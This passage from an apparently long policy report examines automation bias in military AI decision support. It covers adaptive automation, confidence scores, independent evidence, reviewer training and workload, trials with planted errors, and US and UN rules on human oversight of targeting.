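These results support the claim that automation can raise awareness by freeing people from other work. The case for adapting the automation to the person is weaker, because the difference between fixed and adaptive automation was significant for map changes and workload but not for awareness questions.

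The cause of the difference is also unclear. People fell below the threshold in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, and the software then took over at the same point as in the fixed condition, so people in the two conditions had almost the same experience. Parasuraman and colleagues also did not measure how often people caught the target-identification software's mistakes.

Adaptable automation did worse in a study for the US Department of Energy, *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015). After a day of training, participants ran a simulated chemical plant over four sessions. They worked by hand, with intermediate automation that suggested actions for them to choose from, with adaptable automation that let them delegate any of four tasks, or with full automation. The researchers measured how long the plant's readings were outside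 their limits in the minute after a routine change and in the period after a fault.

| Average time outside the limits | After a routine change | After a fault |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 8.0 seconds | 5.8 seconds |
| Intermediate | 6.7 seconds | 7.0 seconds |
| Adaptable | 2.2 seconds | 11.9 seconds |
| Fully automatic | 1.0 second | 16.7 seconds |

Adaptable automation shows the same routine-failure trade-off and falls close to the fully automatic end. People who could choose their own tasks recovered more slowly than people with intermediate automation and scored no higher on awareness, although Le Blanc and colleagues had hoped they would do better on both. However, the awareness test was too easy to reveal much, since average scores were at least 95 per cent of the maximum with every kind of automation.

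People nevertheless rated adaptable automation as the least complex and the least demanding of their attention. If faults are rare, it might still give better average results than intermediate automation. But a unit that wants people to catch the machine's errors should care more about how well they cope with faults than about average results.

Shifting tasks between the crew and the system also means that the crew must keep track of the system's current mode. In Hawley's account, losing track of the mode contributed to the F/A-18 shootdown. An adaptive system might make such mistakes more likely if it changed modes during an attack, when operators have the least time to notice. It could announce each change, as the target-identification software did, but the announcement would then compete with other radio traffic.

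### Confidence scores

A confidence score could help a reviewer decide which labels to check. The score is calibrated if it matches the software's real accuracy, so that 90 per cent of the labels marked "90 per cent" are right. Suppose the reviewer checks only labels scored below 90 per cent. If the software gives a group of labels a score of 95 per cent but only 70 per cent of them are right, she will expect 5 errors in every 100 and let through 30.

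Confidence scores need to be calibrated, but calibration alone is not enough to help operators find errors. Software that is right 99 per cent of the time and shows "99 per cent" beside every label is perfectly calibrated, but its score does not help an operator find the one label in a hundred that is wrong. A useful score also has to be lower when an error is more likely.

People can learn to correct for a badly calibrated confidence score. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an AI's answers with its stated confidence and asked them whether each answer was right. The AI was right half the time, and people had only its stated confidence to judge by. When the AI was overconfident, they accepted 62 per cent of its wrong answers in the first ten of 50 trials, but 19 per cent in the last ten. In those last ten, they also accepted 92 per cent of its right answers.

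They learned this because they were told after every trial whether the AI had been right, feedback that a targeting reviewer may not get. The overconfident AI's scores were still informative, since they were lower for wrong answers than for right ones. When Li and Steyvers reversed this, so that high confidence was a sign of error, 44 per cent of people failed to adapt. An enemy who built decoys that the software confidently mistook for real targets would create a similar problem, and reviewers would not have the immediate feedback.

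Experiments on whether confidence scores improve decisions have given mixed results. Marusich and colleagues cite their own earlier experiment, in which information about the AI's uncertainty helped people more than its prediction alone. In *To Trust or to Think*, adding a confidence score to the explanation made no significant difference. A number takes only a second to read, so confidence scores suit short deadlines better than most designs. But the scores are likely to be least reliable when a case is unlike anything in the software's training data, which is when the operator most needs a warning.

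### Independent evidence

Explanations and confidence scores come from the same machine that may be wrong. Raw data can reveal the mistake if the software misread good data, as the side view did for the air traffic controllers, but wrong data will support the wrong answer. At Minab, an accurate explanation might have been that the building was listed as part of a naval base, and a well-calibrated system could have been very confident about it. A reviewer would have needed evidence from outside the database to catch the error.

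An interface can make such evidence quicker to use, for example by showing the age of each record and the latest image next to the recommendation. It could also display each source separately, because an operator can't see that two sensors disagree once the software has merged their data into one track. Conklin and colleagues cite a study of cybersecurity analysts by Singh and colleagues that recommends giving people evidence instead of recommendations. That fits the finding that wrong recommendations do more harm than wrong information.

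A reviewer can look at an image in seconds, but obtaining one can take hours, so the system would have to request it before the recommendation reached the reviewer. That is possible for most buildings but not for an aircraft that appeared 48 seconds ago. For air defence, the equivalent would be a live feed of friendly flights and their reported problems, which the operator could see at a glance.

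A second source helps only if it is independent of the first. The two Patriot batteries that reported the same false missile were not independent of each other. Software could compare sources and flag disagreements, but operators might then take the absence of a flag as proof that nothing is wrong.

### How the designs compare

The time costs in this table are partly estimates, because most of the experiments had no deadline.

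| Design | Effect on catching the machine's errors | Time cost | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye-tracking cues | Not measured; mission scores rose | Very low | Weak: 25 and 35 students in simulations |
| Explanations in words | People probably accepted more wrong predictions | Reading time, and slower decisions after very persuasive text | Moderate: 320 people, but the result for wrong predictions is exploratory |
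| Display of raw data | Much better response to a first failure | Probably low | Moderate: 48 people with air traffic control experience |
| Forcing step | Errors corrected rose from 8% to 27% | From one click to 30 seconds | Moderate: 199 people online, no deadline |
| Withheld answer | Wrong advice followed fell from 56% to 37% on logic questions | High: nearly doubled relative time on one task | Moderate: about 400 people online, few questions each |
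| Adaptive automation | Not measured; awareness better than by hand, but not clearly better than with fixed automation | Low, apart from noticing each change | Weak: 16 people |
| Adaptable automation | Slower recovery from faults than with intermediate automation | Time to reassign tasks | Weak to moderate: a small group over four sessions |
| Confidence scores | Wrong answers accepted fell from 62% to 19% with practice | Very low | Moderate for learning with immediate feedback, weak for military use |
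| Separately sourced data | Could reveal errors that the machine's own data hide | Low if already on the screen, high if not | Weak: accident inquiries and reasoning, no direct experiment |

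## What can training, staffing, testing and rules do?

Showing reviewers a second source of evidence on the screen does little good if they don't have time to check it or aren't in the habit of doing so. That time and habit depend on how a unit trains and staffs its reviewers, and on whether anyone measures how many errors they catch.

### Training people to expect errors

The simplest training is to tell people about automation bias. When Linda Skitka and colleagues tried this in 2000 with students using a flight simulation, it reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This may be because a warning gives people a reason to question an alert, but when the machine misses something there is no alert to question. A year later, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tested professional aircrews and found no effect from either similar training or on-screen prompts to verify the automation. Neither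 experiment shows whether a warning would still work months later.

Laux and Ruschemeier, two legal scholars, explain that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to enable awareness of automation bias. They argue that the act's focus on providers neglects two causes of the bias, the design of the system and the context in which people use it. The act exempts military systems, but a defence ministry that copied this requirement would be relying on awareness, which failed as a remedy with professional aircrews.

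There is better evidence for letting people see the machine fail. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that those who had experienced rare failures during training checked an automated aid's advice more thoroughly afterwards, though not completely. In the later life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students who had seen an early failure were less likely to follow the final wrong diagnosis. But if the early failure made no difference, a gap that large would still arise by chance about one time in 20, so the effect on decisions is less certain than the effect on checking.

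The extra checking lasted for the rest of the session, a few hours. Nobody seems to have tested whether it lasts through months of accurate operation, which is long enough for success and complacency to reinforce each other. A unit might therefore have to repeat the training, but no experiment has measured how often.

This training could also make people reject good advice. Suppose that, in the targeting unit that receives 60 recommendations an hour, 3 of them wrong, the training raises the share of errors that reviewers catch from 77 to 85 per cent, but also doubles the share of correct recommendations that they reject, from 2 to 4 per cent. Reviewers would approve about 0.24 fewer wrong recommendations an hour and reject 1.14 more good ones. The training would be worthwhile only if a wrong approval were nearly five times as bad as a wrong rejection. Trainers should therefore plant errors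 among many correct answers, and score people on both catching the errors and accepting the correct answers.

Regular practice without the machine is meant to preserve the skill a reviewer needs to judge its answers. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. In Bainbridge's account of process plants, by contrast, manual control is the first skill to fade.

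Skills may fade quickly. In a 2025 study of colonoscopies done without AI, Polish endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before their clinics introduced an AI aid and 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The study was observational, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients may explain part of the drop.

These results suggest that the air-defence operator should spend more time practising judgement, which Patriot training lacked, than working the console. She could spend part of each week classifying recorded tracks from raw radar data and radio messages, and see the software's label and the true identity only afterwards. This would maintain her skill and give her feedback that her job rarely provides. No published experiment appears to have tested such a routine on military targeting staff.

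### Limits on workload

Training can't create time. In the earlier model of a targeting unit, the best check lasted 106 seconds when approving a wrong recommendation was as bad as two hours of delay. At that pace, one reviewer can handle

$$\frac{3600}{106} \approx 34 \text{ recommendations an hour}$$

If one reviewer can check about 34 proposed targets an hour, a unit that receives 600 an hour would need 18 reviewers working without a break. A unit with only two could cap the software's output at about 68 an hour, starting with the most valuable targets. These numbers are illustrative, and a commander can replace them with measured ones. The closest evidence for a cap is research on patent examiners who had less time for each application. Even with a cap, reviewers may not check carefully, as the reported 20-second reviews in Israel suggest.

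Rotating reviewers helps counter mental fatigue. In Norman Mackworth's experiments on wartime watchkeeping, people who alternated half an hour on watch with half an hour of rest avoided most of the decline in detection. But each new reviewer has to learn what has been happening. If a handover requires 15 minutes of overlap, each half-hour watch takes 45 minutes of staff time, which is 50 per cent more even before counting rest. A badly briefed replacement might also know less than the tired person she relieves. Longer watches with a good handover could be safer where the history of each track matters.

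Adding a second reviewer may not prevent over-reliance on automation. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to follow wrong automated directions and to miss events the automation had not flagged. Mosier and colleagues found that this bias also persisted in professional crews.

A second reviewer is more useful with separate evidence. For example, a unit might get 60 recommendations an hour, 3 of them wrong, with half of those errors coming from a database that the reviewers also use. Each reviewer would have two minutes per recommendation, and either could block a strike.

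| Who reviews | Wrong recommendations approved an hour |
|---|---|
| One reviewer, using the database | 1.7 |
| Two reviewers, both using the database | 1.5 |
| One using the database, one using separate evidence that reveals 60 per cent of all errors | 0.7 |

The last row is calculated on the assumption that the separate evidence is equally good at revealing every kind of error. Both versions of double review take twice the staff time. They also raise the number of good recommendations rejected from 1.1 to 2.3 an hour, if each reviewer wrongly rejects 2 per cent. The second reviewer should decide before seeing the first one's verdict, or it will act as another anchor.

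Units also need a rule for slowing down when conditions fall outside the range in which the software was tested. CSET recommends that commanders decide in advance when, where and in what context a unit may use decision support, and prepare their forces to adapt the settings as conditions change. Some triggers for slowing down are visible, such as jamming or refugees arriving in an area that the software's data show as empty.

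To detect changes that would otherwise go unnoticed, the unit could check a random sample of the AI's recommendations against better evidence. Suppose the normal error rate is 5 per cent, and the unit slows down if it finds four or more errors in a sample of 30. If an enemy's new decoys raised the error rate to 20 per cent, the unit would detect the change 88 per cent of the time. If the error rate hadn't changed, the unit would still slow down about 6 per cent of the time. A higher threshold would reduce these false alarms, but the unit would miss more real changes.

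### What delay costs

Officers have a serious objection to all of these limits because they slow decisions. While a reviewer looks for more evidence, an enemy launcher can fire and drive away, and troops under attack can die waiting for support. Over a campaign, the side that decides more slowly has to keep reacting to the other. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcripts, Singapore's delegate argued that air defence threats may arrive within seconds, so a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully while the system operates.

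That is a good argument for missile defence, but it does not apply to a building that has stood in the same place for years. If delay does a tenth as much harm as in the earlier example, the best check in the model lengthens from 106 to 244 seconds. Even that understates the difference, because a unit with hours or days available can obtain a new image or call someone who knows the area. It can also vet fixed targets before a war starts. Staff could have compared the record of the school in Minab with a recent image at any time in the previous decade.

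For missile defence, people can do much of the checking before the attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the same meeting that the laws of war require people to control a weapon's effects, but do not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. Before a shift, a commander can restrict where and when the weapon operates and what kinds of target it can engage. In the Tornado case, narrower criteria for classifying an object as a missile might have helped more than giving the operators a few more seconds to decide.

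Moving ground targets are harder. A vehicle may be in view for ten minutes, which is long enough to question the AI's label but not always long enough to find independent evidence. Whether to wait for that evidence depends on what the unit would lose if the vehicle left, and a general need for speed is not enough to decide this.

### A trial in a working unit

None of this shows whether the people in a commander's own unit catch errors. A useful trial would put trained crews in a simulator with their real software and plant errors in the software's output. The crews would know, as they do at work, that the software makes errors, but not when to expect them.

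The planted errors should be of several kinds. Some wrong labels should conflict with something only the crew has heard, like the radio message about the electrical fault. Some should conflict with raw data on the screen, and some should come from a false record that appears everywhere the crew can look. In some runs, the software should miss a target altogether.

Each crew would work at a normal tempo and at the tempo of a large attack, with and without the software at each. Researchers would also score the software's output as if nobody had reviewed it. The designers could change a scenario's map and call signs so that crews do not recognise it the second time.

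| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Crew with software and crew without, when the software is right | The routine benefit |
| Crew with software and crew without, when the software is wrong | The cost of relying on it |
| Crew with software and software alone | Whether review removes more harm than it adds |
| Normal tempo and high tempo | How fast the catch rate falls as time gets shorter |

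In some runs, the experimenters would freeze the display just after a planted error and ask SAGAT questions. At least one question should have an answer that the software did not supply, such as whether any friendly pilot has reported a problem. The other runs should continue without a freeze until the crew decides, because a freeze could alert them to the error. If crews with the software do worse than unaided crews on the wrong cases and also know less at the freeze, the trade-off is present and lower awareness is a likely reason for it. If they know as much but still follow the label, the problem is how they weigh evidence, and more information might not fix it.

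The main difficulty is the number of crews. Each crew can give only one clean observation of how it handles a first failure. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two catch rates, *d*₁ and *d*₂, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,[d_1(1-d_1) + d_2(1-d_2)]}{(d_1-d_2)^2}$$

crews. If the catch rate falls from 77 to 54 per cent, that is 63 in each group, far more than the eight crews in the nuclear experiment. Testing the same crews under both conditions, or planting several errors for each, would need fewer of them but would measure people who had already seen the software fail.

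An armed force could run the trial more cheaply by spreading the planted errors over a year of normal exercises. Airports similarly test their screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. This would be unsafe in combat, where someone might act on a planted error before the trainers stepped in.

### What the US Air Force has measured

The closest public programme is DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of US Air Force experiments in battle management. In 2025, operators worked on simulated problems, such as choosing which aircraft and weapons to send against a target, with and without software from several teams of developers. The Air Force reported that in the second experiment the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human teams working without it. In the third, the Air Force reported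 that 97 per cent of the best software's solutions were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the solutions that people produced without it.

These results strongly support the rival claim that AI helps people who are short of time, and they weaken the objection that faster plans must be worse. But the last comparison is between the best software and people in general, and an armed force cannot be sure of buying the best software.

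The published summaries report speed, the number of options and their quality. They do not report how often operators caught an invalid recommendation, how often they rejected a valid one, or what they knew that the software had not told them. If 3 per cent of recommendations are invalid, a unit that receives 600 an hour gets 18 invalid ones, and the summaries do not show how many of those the operators would miss. A later experiment could measure this with few changes, by planting errors and freezing some runs. Thirty times as many options also means far more to review unless the software narrows them down, but in the simulated ground battle, ranking the options was enough to mislead people.

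### What the rules require

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" allows the level to differ between missile defence and a planned strike, but the directive sets no minimum for how much time or information people must have. It also requires realistic testing of the weapon and training in its limits, but does not require a unit to show how often its operators catch the weapon's errors.

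Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that the directive does not cover AI-DSS that analyse intelligence or recommend targets. The boundary is slightly less clear than that, because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that identifies possible targets and cues them to an operator. The directive could therefore cover the label on an air-defence console as part of the weapon, but it does not cover a separate platform such as Maven, which sends recommendations to people who then choose a weapon. An officer may face the same risk of automation bias in both cases.

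On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The update, due by 3 September, was still pending in late July. CSIS wants policy to treat the whole software-driven chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right, which could bring decision support under the rules. The memorandum's aim, as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego warned that an update that significantly reduced safeguards and disrupted reviews would risk friendly fire and civilian harm, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

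O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual US defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. That authority is necessary, but it does not ensure careful review, because even an officer who spends 20 seconds on each name on a target list has it.

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched and more than 50 states have endorsed, applies more broadly. The State Department counts decision-support systems among the military AI capabilities it covers. It says states should train the people who use or approve these systems to understand their limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". That is the right goal, but a lecture would satisfy the training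 clause, and the declaration is not legally binding. It also calls for rigorous testing of military AI, but not of the people who check it.

The United Nations text also names automation bias, but covers only autonomous weapons. A group of government experts met for three years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), says states should take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The draft defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. An AI-DSS falls outside this definition because it leaves the decision to a person, although that person must still decide whether to accept its recommendation on every target.

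People can still show automation bias when they decide to activate an autonomous weapon or when they watch for a reason to stop it. The draft gives no guidance for those moments. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition campaigning for a treaty, welcomed the clause but asked states to discuss where the risk would arise and which measures could prevent it.

Two changes to the draft text bear directly on human awareness. The December draft said states should ensure, through testing and training, that the people responsible understand a weapon's capabilities and limits. In the last week of talks, the chair changed the corresponding paragraph to require only that these "can be understood", because understanding itself is hard to ensure, according to a United Nations transcript. A state might meet the new standard, but not the old one, by providing a clear manual that nobody has read. The December draft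 also suggested limiting the number of engagements a weapon could carry out by itself, which is the nearest equivalent to a cap on decisions per reviewer. By the last week, the ICRC was asking for that reference to be put back.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The chair's summary of the report, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript, listed measures to reduce risk but did not mention automation bias. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia and the United States, among others, weakened the text, but that 76 states now support negotiating a treaty. The report is not a treaty, and Türkiye said it creates no new legal obligations, according to a United Nations transcript.

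### Two sets of recommendations

CSET and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy both address decision support directly. CSET writes mainly for commanders, while the institute's memo, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, is about Pentagon policy and purchasing.

| Subject | CSET | The institute | Support from experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach limits; examine and qualify operators in lethal operations | Teach failure modes to operators, commanders and technical staff | Mixed for explanations, better for experience of failures; none found for exams |
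| Conditions of use | Commanders set the time, place and context | Guidelines for human oversight in Directive 3000.09 | Indirect |
| Review | Certify units regularly | Review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage | None found for either as a remedy |
| Responsibility | A Responsible AI Officer in each unit | A named person accountable for each engagement | Some for accountability |
| Records | Document incidents and harms | Keep logs and the AI's written reasoning | Weak for written reasoning as a help to reviewers |

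The evidence on accountability comes from another experiment by Skitka and colleagues in 2000. Students using an automated aid made fewer errors if they knew beforehand that they would be accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. They also had enough information to check the aid. Naming an officer as responsible for a strike may have less effect if she has neither the time nor the evidence to find an error, and she could be blamed for a decision that others shaped.

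The institute calls for reviewing every target at each stage. Without a cap on the number of targets, this could backfire at a high tempo, as hurried checks did in the earlier model. The AI's written reasoning may not help reviewers much, but investigators could use the logs to see what a reviewer opened before approving a strike.

The institute also wants AI tested under time pressure, but mainly to check that the software still follows its operators' intent. CSET's certification cycle is better suited to testing the people, because a unit would have to pass again after new staff arrived or the software changed. CSET suggests sharing performance metrics with data scientists and testers. If those metrics included the share of planted errors that reviewers caught at wartime speed and the share of good recommendations they rejected, a commander could use the unit's own results to set its caseload.
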